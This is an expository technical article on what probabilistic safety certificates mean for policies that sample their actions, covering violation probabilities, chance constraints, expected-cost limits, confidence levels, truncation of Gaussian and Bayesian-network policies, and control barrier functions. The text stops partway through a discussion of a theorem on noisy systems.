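# What a safety certificate can mean for a policy that samples its actions

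## Policies that sample their actions, and the parts of a certificate

A policy is the rule by which a controller or an AI system picks its next action from what it has observed. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation. A sampling policy draws each action from a probability distribution, so one run can end in an accident while another from the same start does not. A safety certificate for a sampling policy is a bound on the probability of an accident, supported by a proof or a statistical argument. Researchers have computed such bounds for simulated cars and pendulums and, more recently, for software agents controlled by a language model. The number alone means little, because a failure probability of 3 percent could refer to one second of driving or to a year of it.

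### The loop of state, action and next state

At each step the system is in a state $s_t$, the policy draws an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a next state $s_{t+1}$. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, build the loop from an initial distribution $\mu$, a policy $\pi$ and a transition rule $P$:

$$s_0\sim\mu,\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

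Together these fix the probability of everything that can happen in a run. A deterministic policy is the special case that puts all its probability on one action. Now mark off an unsafe set $U$, the states that count as a failure once entered, and choose a horizon of $T$ steps. The violation probability is the probability of entering $U$ at least once within the horizon:

$$\Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T).$$

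An episode is one run from start to end, such as a flight, a conversation, or an agent's task. The deployment is all the episodes covered by one certificate, across every user and every copy of the policy.

Many policies use more than the current state. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* defines a language-model agent's policy as a map from the whole history of observations, actions and rewards to a distribution over actions, because the agent cannot observe the underlying state directly.

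The actions in this 2026 survey are mostly tokens, the word fragments a language model builds its text from. In *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) write the action as a fixed function of the history and of random numbers that are independent of everything else. Once those numbers are fixed, the policy is deterministic.

A robot's policy often consists of a deterministic controller plus noise. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) analyses two versions. In the first, the action is $\mu_\theta(s)+\varepsilon$, with fresh zero-mean noise $\varepsilon$ at every step. If the noise is Gaussian, the policy's support, the region where its actions can fall, is the whole action space, so every steering angle is possible, even if improbable. The second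 version perturbs the controller's parameters once, at the start of the episode, and keeps them fixed until the end. This difference can matter a great deal for safety. Suppose each draw has a 0.01 probability of causing a crash, whatever the state. With one draw per episode, the probability of a crash is 0.01, and with 100 independent draws it is $1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$.

A language model samples its text one token at a time, and the probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The softmax function turns the model's score $z_i$ for each token into a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. The exponential is never zero, so at any positive temperature every token has a nonzero probability unless the operator cuts off the unlikely ones.

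Tool-using agents sample an action in more than one step. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) writes the probability of a tool call as the probability of choosing the tool times the probabilities of its arguments. An agent that picks a delete tool with probability 0.02, and then a production directory with probability 0.1, issues that call with probability 0.002. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent first samples a passage of reasoning and then a call that depends on it, so the risk of a dangerous call is an average over all the reasoning the model might sample. A call that is very unlikely after one passage may be likely after another.

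### Why policies sample

Much of the noise in robot policies is there for training. Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and reward, needs to try actions that the policy does not yet favour. The engineer can switch the noise off afterwards. Montenegro and colleagues show that, under smoothness conditions, switching it off changes the expected total cost by at most $L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the noise, $d$ the number of action dimensions and $L$ a smoothness constant. This bound alone does not transfer a safety certificate from the noisy policy to the noiseless one, because a failure indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the unsafe set and may not meet the smoothness conditions.

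Randomness can be what makes a policy safe against an opponent. In *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014) describe four evenly spaced robots circling a 100-metre fence at one metre per second, so that a robot passes each point every 25 seconds. An intruder who knows the schedule and needs 20 seconds to get through can wait for a robot to pass and succeed every time. If the robots turn around at random, the intruder can no longer be sure of succeeding. Agmon and colleagues compute the turning probability that maximises the chance of detection at the weakest point of the fence. Randomised patrols remain common in later work, according to *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025).

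Identical machines also need chance to stop acting identically. If they all run the same deterministic program from a symmetric position, then when one declares itself leader, they all do. In *Pattern Formation for Fat Robots with Lights* (2023), each of $n$ robots instead flips a coin that succeeds with probability $1/n$, and they repeat the round until exactly one succeeds. A round works with probability $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, which is about 0.39 for ten robots, so the chance that they still have no leader after ten rounds is under 1 percent. That chance never reaches zero because, as *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) explains, if some fixed number of rounds always sufficed, one could write the coin flips into the program in advance and get a deterministic solution, which cannot exist. The robots elect a leader almost surely (with probability one), but without a guaranteed deadline.

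Some trade-offs also require a randomised policy. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give a one-step example with two actions, where the variance of the reward must not exceed one half. The first action always gives a reward of 0, and the second gives a reward with mean 1 and variance 1. A deterministic policy has to take the first action. A policy that takes the second with probability $p$ has mean reward $p$ and variance $2p-p^2$, which meets the limit for $p$ up to about $0.29$. More generally, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the best policy for a decision problem with constraints on expected costs may need to randomise in as many states as there are constraints.

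The same arithmetic applies to a limit on failures. If a fast route has a 2 percent risk, a slow route has none, and the limit is 1 percent, a policy that chooses between them with a fair coin meets the limit exactly, although half of its episodes run at twice the permitted risk. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) argues against such policies with the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and offers an efficient method for finding near-optimal deterministic policies.

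With language models the motive is usually plainer. Higher temperatures give more varied text, at some cost in coherence.

### Where the chance comes from

A certificate can average over several kinds of chance, and the action draw is only one of them. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured its effect by putting 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds. An automated judge classified each response as refusal, partial answer or compliance, and its verdict changed at least once for 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model. When the temperature was fixed at 1.0 and only the seed varied, the verdict changed for 13 to 24 percent. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, it still changed for 5 to 12 percent. Larsen attributes these remaining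 changes to inconsistency in the judge, which alone accounts for at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model, and to rounding differences on graphics processors, which mean that a deployed model may not be deterministic even at temperature 0.

The environment adds its own randomness after the policy samples an action. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) tests its method on a grid where moves slip with probability 0.16 and in a simulated file system where tool calls misfire with probability 0.12.

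Another part of a certificate is the starting state or, for a language model, the prompt. In Larsen's tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied in 5.9 percent of its responses overall, but it complied with one request for harmful instructions in 8 of 20 responses. An average over prompts holds only for users who send the same mix of prompts as the test set, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who sends the worst prompt repeatedly.

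Last, if the issuer estimates anything from data, the data are a random draw too.

For each of the first three sources, the issuer can average or take the worst case, and published certificates differ in this choice. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, average over the action draws alone. Their environment is deterministic, and their bound holds from the worst starting state and is not estimated from data. Baheri and Wei average over the environment and take the worst case over every controller, randomising or not, whose actions pass through a shield. A shield is a filter that lets only permitted actions reach the environment. Certificates of 3 percent from these two methods would therefore not be comparable.

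### Violation probability and confidence

Data bring in a second probability, and readers easily confuse it with the first. Garatti, Manieri and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making*, define the risk $V(z)$ of a design $z$ as the probability that it fails a requirement under a fresh draw of the uncertain conditions. But the designer chose $z$ by looking at a random dataset, so $V(z)$ is itself random. The guarantee then has one probability inside another:

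$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\big(V(z)\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-\beta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds the violation probability and $1-\beta$ is the confidence, the probability over datasets that the method yields a true bound. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) usefully gives the two probability measures separate symbols.

The two probabilities describe different kinds of failure. If the violation probability is 0.01, then 10,000 episodes will include about 100 failures, scattered among the rest. If the dataset was one of the unlucky 5 percent, the bound may be false for all 10,000 episodes, and running more of them will not correct it.

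They also differ in price. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses a standard result for convex design problems with $n$ decision variables, by which it is enough to draw

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+n\Big)$$

independent samples. With $n=10$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0.05$ that is 2,600 samples. Cutting $\beta$ to one in a million raises the number only to 4,764, while cutting $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 raises it to 25,992. A very high confidence figure is therefore cheap, and no reason to be impressed by a weak $\varepsilon$.

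Baheri and Wei show that a certificate can be wrong if its issuer ignores the role of chance in the data. They logged 4,000 episodes of a competent agent in which the harmful sequences of calls never occurred. Treating the observed frequencies as exact gave a certified risk of zero, but an adversarial controller then caused harm with probability 1. Their method allows for estimation error at 95 percent confidence. On the grid, where they could compute the true risk, they ran the method on 100 fresh datasets at each of two sample sizes, and the true worst-case risk was below the certified figure every time.

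### The parts, filled in

A complete certificate has eight parts. The example below comes from Bacci and Parker's cruise-control benchmark, in which a neural network controls a car that is following another car.

| Part | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Policy and sampling settings | One trained network; at each step the controller draws "accelerate" or "brake", both at 1 m/s², from the softmax probabilities |
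| Model of the environment | Known equations of motion without randomness; the lead car holds 28 m/s |
| Unsafe set | The rear car's position is ahead of the lead car's |
| Starting conditions | Any gap from 3 to 10 m and any speed from 26 to 32 m/s |
| Horizon | 7 steps |
| Violation probability | At most 0.031 from every start |
| Confidence | None needed: the bound comes from the equations and the network's weights, not from a statistical estimate |
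| Assumptions | The controller knows the state exactly, the car carries out each action as chosen, and real cars obey the equations |

The 0.031 figure is an upper bound, not an estimate. Coarser groupings of the states gave bounds as high as 0.62 on the same benchmark.

The certificate must also state the horizon. The starting conditions include a car 3 metres behind the lead and 4 m/s faster. Even if it brakes at every step, it needs 4 seconds to lose the extra speed, and in that time it would close $4\cdot4-\tfrac12\cdot4^2=8$ metres, so a collision is certain under any policy. The bound of 0.031 can hold only because the seven steps end before the gap closes. Without the horizon, a reader could take the certificate to mean that 97 percent of drives are safe, even though every drive from this start ends in a collision.

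If a certificate states the horizon but omits the sampling settings, an engineer who wants predictable behaviour might have the controller always take the likelier action. Suppose that, from some start, only seven accelerations in a row cause a collision within the horizon, and that the network gives acceleration a probability of 0.6 at each of those steps. The sampling policy collides with probability $0.6^7\approx0.028$, which is within the bound, but a controller that always takes the likelier action accelerates seven times and always collides. Less randomness is not necessarily safer in a language model either. In Larsen's tests, compliance with harmful requests was lowest, at 3.0 percent, at the highest temperature, perhaps because the text there was less coherent.

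## Choosing what the certificate claims

A certificate can make several different claims about the same unsafe set and horizon. In the table, $U$ is the unsafe set, $T$ the horizon, $\varepsilon$ a small probability, $c$ a nonnegative cost, $B$ a limit on total cost, and $\gamma$ a discount factor of at most 1, which makes later costs count for less.

| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety on every run | $s_t\notin U$ for all $t$, on every run that the policy and the environment can produce |
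| Almost-sure safety | $\Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\ge 0)=0$ |
| Bound over an unlimited horizon | $\Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\ge 0)\le\varepsilon$ |
| Bound over a finite horizon (joint chance constraint) | $\Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T)\le\varepsilon$ |
| Individual chance constraint | $\Pr(s_t\in U)\le\varepsilon$ for each $t\le T$ |
| Limit on expected cumulative cost | $\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big]\le B$ |

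The first five claims are ordered from strongest to weakest, and each implies the ones below it. The cost limit has no fixed place in this order because its strength depends on what the cost measures.

### From every run down to each step

Almost-sure safety ignores runs whose total probability is zero, so it differs from safety on every run only where something varies continuously. If a controller draws its steering angle uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees, and the car crashes only at exactly 3 degrees, a crash is possible but has probability zero. For a language model, the two guarantees are the same, because any text that leads to a failure does so after finitely many tokens, each with positive probability, so every possible failure has positive probability.

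If a policy can sample a dangerous action only at its first step, with probability 0.01, it is not almost surely safe, but it meets a 1 percent risk bound over an unlimited horizon. Engineers often have to settle for a bound of this kind. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) explains that there is usually some chance of a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle out of its permitted region. In the paper's example, a small passenger aircraft flies from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts. Its flight plan limits the probability of missing its goals to 1 percent and the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone to 0.0001 percent.

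A bound over an unlimited horizon also holds over every finite one, but a finite-horizon bound does not extend to an unlimited horizon if the danger persists. If the chance of failing at the next step is at least $p > 0$ from every safe state, the chance of surviving $T$ steps is at most $(1-p)^T$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) defines safety only up to a fixed horizon for this reason, since a system with unbounded random disturbances eventually leaves its safe set with probability one. An unlimited horizon is realistic when the danger ends, for example when a robot docks and switches off.

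The individual chance constraint treats each step separately. Let $N$ be the number of steps that an episode spends in the unsafe set. Then

$$\max_{t\le T}\Pr(s_t\in U)\ \le\ \Pr(s_t\in U\ \text{for some}\ t\le T)\ \le\ \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Pr(s_t\in U)\ =\ \mathbb E[N].$$

Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 probability of being unsafe. If the steps are independent, the probability that the episode contains at least one unsafe step is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5 percent. If the only danger is a sensor that is broken from the start in 1 episode out of 10,000 and makes every step unsafe, that probability is 0.01 percent. If no episode contains two unsafe steps, it is 10 percent. An issuer who doesn't know how the steps depend on each other can certify only that the probability is at most 10 percent.

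If the system cannot leave the unsafe set, the probability that it is unsafe at step $T$ equals the probability that it has been unsafe at any step up to $T$. For example, a crashed car stays crashed, so the probability that it is in a crashed state at step $T$ already includes every earlier crash. The two probabilities can differ for a drone that can fly into a no-fly zone and out again.

A per-step claim is stronger if it is conditional, meaning that from every safe state the next step is also safe with probability at least $1-p$. Mestres, Werner and colleagues prove that an episode of $T$ steps is then safe throughout with probability at least $(1-p)^T$. For this bound to guarantee at most a 1 percent chance of an unsafe step in a 1,000-step episode, $p$ must be at most $1-0.99^{1/1000}$, or about 1 in 100,000.

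Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) write in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that per-step constraints are popular for systems that run indefinitely, where the probability of never failing is typically zero. They argue that a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful for a task with an end.

### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with random transitions, a reward to maximise and a limit on expected cumulative cost. According to *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024), this is one of the most popular ways to express safety, partly because costs add up over steps as rewards do, so similar algorithms can handle both.

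An average can hide rare disasters. Take one policy that costs 1 in every episode, and another that costs 100 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the rest. Both have an expected cost of 1, but only the policy with the steady cost always keeps to a limit of 1. For a total cost $C$ that is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(C\ge k)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb E[C]}{k}.$$

So at most 1 percent of episodes can cost 100 or more, but nearly all could cost slightly more than 1. A small violation probability also doesn't imply a small expected cost. If a drone enters a no-fly zone in 1 percent of its flights and stays for 1,000 steps each time, it spends an average of 10 steps per flight there.

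Constrained Markov decision processes, as Altman formulated them, can bound the probability of failure if the designer chooses a suitable cost, so Ono and colleagues' objection that they can bound only the expected cost is too strong. If every unsafe step has cost 1 and there is no discounting, the expected cost is $\mathbb E[N]$, and by the inequality above a limit on it also limits the violation probability. If only the first entry into the unsafe set has cost 1 and all other steps have cost 0, the expected cost equals the violation probability, but the state then has to record whether an entry has already happened.

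Discounting weakens this link. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, work out by how much. They charge 1 for each unsafe step and allow an average of $\varepsilon/(T+1)$ per step. Without discounting, this keeps the violation probability below $\varepsilon$. With discounting, it guarantees only $\varepsilon\kappa$, where

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{T+1}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{-t}.$$

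For 1,000 steps and $\gamma=0.999$, a nominal allowance of 1 percent becomes 1.7 percent. For $\gamma=0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 2,300 and the certificate guarantees nothing. Even a policy that is certain to fail at the last step, and only there, would pass, because after discounting that failure counts for only about 0.00004, and the limit is 0.001. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues nevertheless found that training went better with some discounting. They therefore divide the allowance by $\kappa$, which restores the guarantee but makes the policy more cautious.

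A policy can also meet a limit on expected cost at the start of an episode and then, partway through, take an action whose expected cost is above the limit. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50 percent chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks incurs a cost of 10 in wheel damage. The limit on expected cost is 5. Before choosing, the rover gets a sensor reading that is right 80 percent of the time. If the reading indicates rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A is 8; otherwise it is 2. Both readings are equally likely, so a policy that always takes tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5 at the start, which meets the limit. But in half of its runs, it enters tunnel A with an expected cost of 8, even though the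 other tunnel has no rocks.

Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". They instead apply the limit after every possible history, so the cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must never exceed it. Under this rule, the rover has to avoid tunnel A after a bad reading.

A stricter option is to limit the accumulated cost itself with probability one:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\le B\Big)=1.$$

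*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) trains policies for this claim by adding the remaining budget to the state, so that the policy can act more cautiously as the budget runs low.

### Every start or the average start

A bound can hold from every starting state or prompt $x$, or only on average over a distribution $D$ of them:

$$\Pr\nolimits_x(\text{failure})\le\varepsilon\ \ \text{for every }x,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\Pr\nolimits_x(\text{failure})\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

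The worst-case bound implies the average one, but the average bound does not imply the worst-case one. A model that always fails on one of 1,000 equally common prompts, and never on the others, has an average failure probability of only 0.001. If the average is at most $\varepsilon$, then for a prompt that makes up a share $w$ of the traffic, the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon/w$, which is no limit when $w$ is $\varepsilon$ or less.

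A claim that the policy is safe with probability one, averaged over prompts from $D$, is nearly a claim about every prompt, because the average failure probability can be zero only if every prompt with positive probability under $D$ has a failure probability of zero. The claim still doesn't cover prompts that $D$ never produces. For a given policy, Abate and colleagues define the set of states from which the system almost surely never leaves a chosen region. If that region is the complement of the unsafe set, the set they define contains exactly the starting states for which a claim of almost-sure safety is true.

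Averages hide even more when the cost can be negative, as it often is in language model training. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a common set-up in which a second model gives each response a harm score $C$, and a response counts as safe if $C\le 0$. If the responses to two prompts score −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although half of the responses are unsafe. In the paper's tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained under such an average limit had a mean score of −6.92, but only 76.74 percent of its responses were safe by the same scoring.

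Peng and colleagues instead penalise $\mathbb E[\max(C,0)]$, so that very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. This raised the share of safe responses to 91.46 percent, a large improvement but still far from safety on every prompt. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a similar-looking penalty but averages before taking the maximum. With a limit of zero, its penalty is $\max(\mathbb E[C],0)$, which is 0 for the two prompts above, while the penalty of Peng and colleagues is 2.5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* acknowledges that its objective enforces safety only in expectation, and argues that enforcing it on each sample would mean optimising against the worst possible response, which makes training brittle.

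A guarantee about average harm is still only about the average, however high the confidence. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) provides a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model meets a limit on expected harm. Even with 95 percent confidence that the model meets this limit, the share of harmless responses could be well below 95 percent.

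### One policy or all of them

A certificate can cover one policy, fixed in advance, or every policy in a class. If it covers one policy, the bound no longer applies once someone retrains that policy or changes its temperature. A bound for a whole class, such as the one for Baheri and Wei's shield, still holds after such changes, but it can be no better than the worst policy in the class allows.

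If the class contains every deterministic policy that may use the history, adding sampling policies does not raise the bound. A sampling policy is deterministic once its random numbers are fixed, so its violation probability is an average of deterministic policies' violation probabilities and cannot exceed the highest of them.

"For every start there is a safe policy" is a weaker claim than "there is one policy that is safe from every start". Suppose that either the left or the right brake of a car is broken, and that the safe manoeuvre for each fault is unsafe for the other. Each fault has a safe policy, but a controller that cannot tell which brake is broken has no policy that is safe for both. Even when the controller can see the start, the best policy under a risk limit generally depends on it, according to *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011).

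### What speaks for each claim

When one failure ends everything, as in a plane crash, it makes sense to bound the probability of any violation during the episode. This bound is a poor choice when failures can repeat and each one adds harm. The optimal policy that Schmid and colleagues derive has to remember whether a violation has already happened. After one, further violations in that run don't affect the constraint, so the policy pursues its ordinary objective alone. For wheel wear, money spent or minor rule breaches, a limit on cost fits better. An expected-cost limit is enough if the operator runs many episodes and can tolerate a bad one. If a single overspend does serious damage, the limit should apply to each run.

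Expected costs are also the easiest to compute with. For a finite model with limits on long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* finds the optimal policy by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem. A joint chance constraint is harder because it applies to all the steps jointly. Planners often replace it with a limit on the sum of the per-step violation probabilities, which is safe but, as Schmid and colleagues note, overly cautious over long horizons.

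Stricter claims usually reduce performance, as Wachi and colleagues point out, and Sootla and colleagues measured some of this loss. In simulated robot navigation, most runs of their policies earned as much reward as runs of a method whose limit applies only on average, but a few did much worse and lowered the mean. A few runs also broke the limit that was meant to hold with probability one. The theory assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit, but training has to use a finite one.

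The average limit had its own problem in their tests. On a double pendulum with no randomness in its motion, it led to policies that put the task first from some starting positions and safety first from others. Ho and colleagues consider worst-case limits too conservative for a rover that is never sure what lies ahead, so their own limit still averages over what the rover cannot know.

### Questions for a reviewer

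Suppose a vendor writes that "with 99 percent probability, the agent makes no unauthorised call". If this refers to each call, and a task has 50 independent calls, about 39 percent of tasks will include an unauthorised one. If it refers to each task, the figure is at most 1 percent. These questions help to classify such a sentence:

1. Does the number limit a probability, an expected cost or an average score? If it is a score, can negative values offset harmful ones?
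2. Does a probability refer to one step or to the whole episode, and how many steps can an episode have?
3. If the claim limits a cost, is there a discount factor, and how much does a failure at the last step still count?
4. Does the limit apply only at the start, or again after everything the policy might observe along the way?
5. Do the words "for every prompt" (or "from every state") come before the probability, or is the prompt one of the things the probability averages over?
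6. Does the claim cover one policy with fixed sampling settings, or a class of policies? Could someone choose the policy after seeing the start?
7. If the claim mentions confidence, which quantity does the issuer have confidence in?

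## Checking a claim of safety with probability one

A reviewer can refute a claim of almost-sure safety by finding one way to fail that has positive probability. Suppose a run reaches a certain state with probability $q$, the policy draws a dangerous action there with probability $p$, and this action leads to failure with probability $r$. The violation probability is then at least $qpr$. If $q=0.01$, $p=0.001$ and $r=0.1$, this bound is one in a million. The claim is therefore false, although a test of 100,000 runs would probably show no failure. When states and actions vary continuously, each exact value usually has probability zero, so the reviewer has to find a region of states and a region of actions with positive probability.

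Proving the claim is harder, because the issuer has to rule out every such path. The usual way is to find an invariant set, a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state. The system must be unable to leave this set, whatever action the policy draws from its support and whatever the environment does next.

Many policies fail this test because nothing restricts their support. A language model that samples from all its tokens fails if even one text leads to an accident, and a controller with Gaussian noise fails if it can reach states from which some range of actions causes an accident.

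### Small risks over unlimited time

Let $p_t$ be the probability of failing at step $t$, given that the run has been safe until then. The probability of surviving $T$ steps is the product of the survival probabilities of the single steps, and it has a simple upper limit:

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)\ \le\ \exp\Big(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big).$$

This limit is zero if the risk per step stays above a fixed positive level. With a constant risk of 1 in a million per step, half of all runs have failed by about 693,000 steps. A controller that draws ten actions a second reaches that point in a little over 19 hours.

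A risk that shrinks towards zero may still be too large. If the risk at step $k$ is $1/k$, starting from $k=2$, the probability of surviving through step $n$ is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdots\tfrac{n-1}{n}=1/n$, which also goes to zero. With a risk of $1/k^2$ the result is different. Each factor is $(k-1)(k+1)/k^2$, most of the terms cancel, and the product up to step $n$ is

$$\prod_{k=2}^{n}\Big(1-\frac1{k^2}\Big)=\frac{n+1}{2n}.$$

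This tends to one half. In general, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the risks have a finite sum and no step is certain to fail. It is one only if the risk is zero at every step.

Proofs of almost-sure results sometimes blur the difference between finitely many failures and none. The Borel–Cantelli lemma states that if the probabilities of a list of events have a finite sum, then almost surely only finitely many of the events happen. Some may still happen. For example, if the risks of failure at steps $k = 2, 3, \ldots$ are independent and equal to $1/k^2$, their sum is finite, yet half of the runs fail at least once. *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models* (2025) uses this lemma in a proof of almost-sure safety and stability for a policy that samples its actions from a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into an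 output in many small steps. The theorem assumes bounded dynamics and allows the state an additive error on top of its decay. A reviewer of such a guarantee has to check that, despite this error, the state stays inside the safe region from the first step, not only eventually.

Proving that a system will eventually fail requires a lower limit on the risk per step. With an upper limit, the product gives only a minimum probability of survival, so it does not show that the system will fail. Mestres, Werner and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot in a corridor, with controllers designed to keep the risk per step below 0.1. Over 20 steps this guarantees survival with probability only $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$, but in 400 runs with each controller the share of failures was far below the permitted 88 percent.

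### Cutting off the tails of a Gaussian policy

If a controller draws its steering angle from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and any angle beyond 10 degrees to either side causes a crash, the safe limit is five standard deviations from the mean. The probability of a crash is then about 5.7 in 10 million per step and about 44 percent over a million steps, and a crash is certain over unlimited time. With a limit six standard deviations from the mean, the probability would be 0.2 percent over a million steps but 86 percent over a billion.

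Truncating the distribution solves this problem. The controller discards any angle beyond the limit and draws again, so the probability of an unsafe angle is exactly zero. The density of every permitted angle rises by less than one part in a million. Truncation has a larger effect when the mean is close to the limit. If the mean lies on the limit, the controller discards half its draws, and its average action moves inward by 0.8 standard deviations. Restricted decoding applies the same idea to language models by giving forbidden tokens probability zero.

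Truncation makes the policy safe only if the truncated set of actions is safe, which depends on where those actions lead. For example, no single move is dangerous for a drone that is in the middle of a corridor two metres wide and can move up to 10 centimetres sideways per step. But if the drone draws from the same range wherever it is, it eventually hits a wall with probability one, because from any position a long enough series of moves to one side has positive probability. The permitted range therefore has to shrink near the walls. If the drone has momentum, there are also states from which no action can prevent a collision, and the permitted range must keep the drone out of those too. The issuer therefore still has to find an invariant set.

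### Safe weight sets for Bayesian neural networks

Sometimes the randomness lies in the policy's weights. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed number. Sampling all the weights gives an ordinary network, which computes the action. If the weights are Gaussian, the action can typically take any value, so Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues describe such policies as usually unsafe by default in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021). They consider a high probability of safety insufficient, since a 99.9 percent guarantee per car is too weak for millions of cars.

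The repair truncates the weight distribution so that each weight stays within a given radius of its mean. A program then searches for an invariant set of states, which the system cannot leave whichever permitted weights the policy draws at each step. The program starts with a small radius and increases it until the search fails or runs out of time. In use, the policy rejects any draw outside the largest certified radius. Because the environment in this work is deterministic, the certificate covers every run, which is a stronger guarantee than almost-sure safety.

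Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: keeping an unstable linear system near a fixed point, keeping an inverted pendulum from falling over, and dodging an approaching intruder. For each task they trained two networks, one with random weights only in its output layer and one with all weights random. The table gives the largest radius they certified, in standard deviations of a weight. The last two columns can be calculated from the other figures if the weights are independent Gaussians.

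| Task and random layers | Random weights | Certified radius | Probability that a whole draw is permitted | Spread left in each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, output layer | 17 | 2 | 45% | 88% |
| Linear system, all layers | 65 | 0.5 | about $10^{-27}$ | 28% |
| Pendulum, output layer | 17 | 2 | 45% | 88% |
| Pendulum, all layers | 65 | 1.5 | 1 in 11,000 | 74% |
| Intruder, output layer | 51 | 2 | 9% | 88% |
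| Intruder, all layers | 115 | 1.5 | 1 in 15 million | 74% |

The successful searches behind these figures took between 40 seconds and 15 minutes.

A policy that redraws all its weights whenever one is out of range would never finish in the second case. But the limits apply to each weight separately, so the policy can redraw only the weights that are out of range and still get the same distribution. Even at a radius of half a standard deviation, each weight needs only 2.6 draws on average.

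The certificate covers only the truncated policy, not the original one. Truncation keeps each weight's mean but reduces its spread, by almost three quarters in the second case. Engineers use Bayesian networks largely because the spread of the weights represents what the network has not learned from its data, so the truncated network appears more certain than the data justify. It also explores less, which matters because Lechner and colleagues propose using the certified sets for safe trial and error during training. Their experiments measured the certified radius and the search time, but not how well the truncated policies do their tasks.

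The certificate also depends on the equations of motion. The benchmark's pendulum, for example, follows a piecewise linear approximation of the real dynamics. Lechner and colleagues leave environments with their own randomness to future work. Truncating the policy may not be enough in such environments.

### A refuted theorem about noisy systems

An issuer can truncate the policy's distribution but not the distribution of environmental noise, such as wind. If that noise is unbounded, the controller has to push the system away from the edge of the safe region. Engineers often design this push with a control barrier function, a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller may choose any action that does not let $h$ fall too fast. Without noise, it is enough to keep the rate of change of $h$ at or above $-h$, because $h$ then stays at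 or above its starting value times $e^{-t}$, which is always positive.

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended this rule to systems with continuous noise. The change of $h$ over a short time is then

$$dh=m\,dt+\sigma\,dW.$$

Here $m$ is the average rate of change, which the controller can influence, and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise. The term $W$ is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time $t$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $t$. Clark's theorem on zero-control barrier functions stated that if the controller keeps $m\ge-h$ wherever $h$ is positive, the system stays in the safe region forever with probability one.

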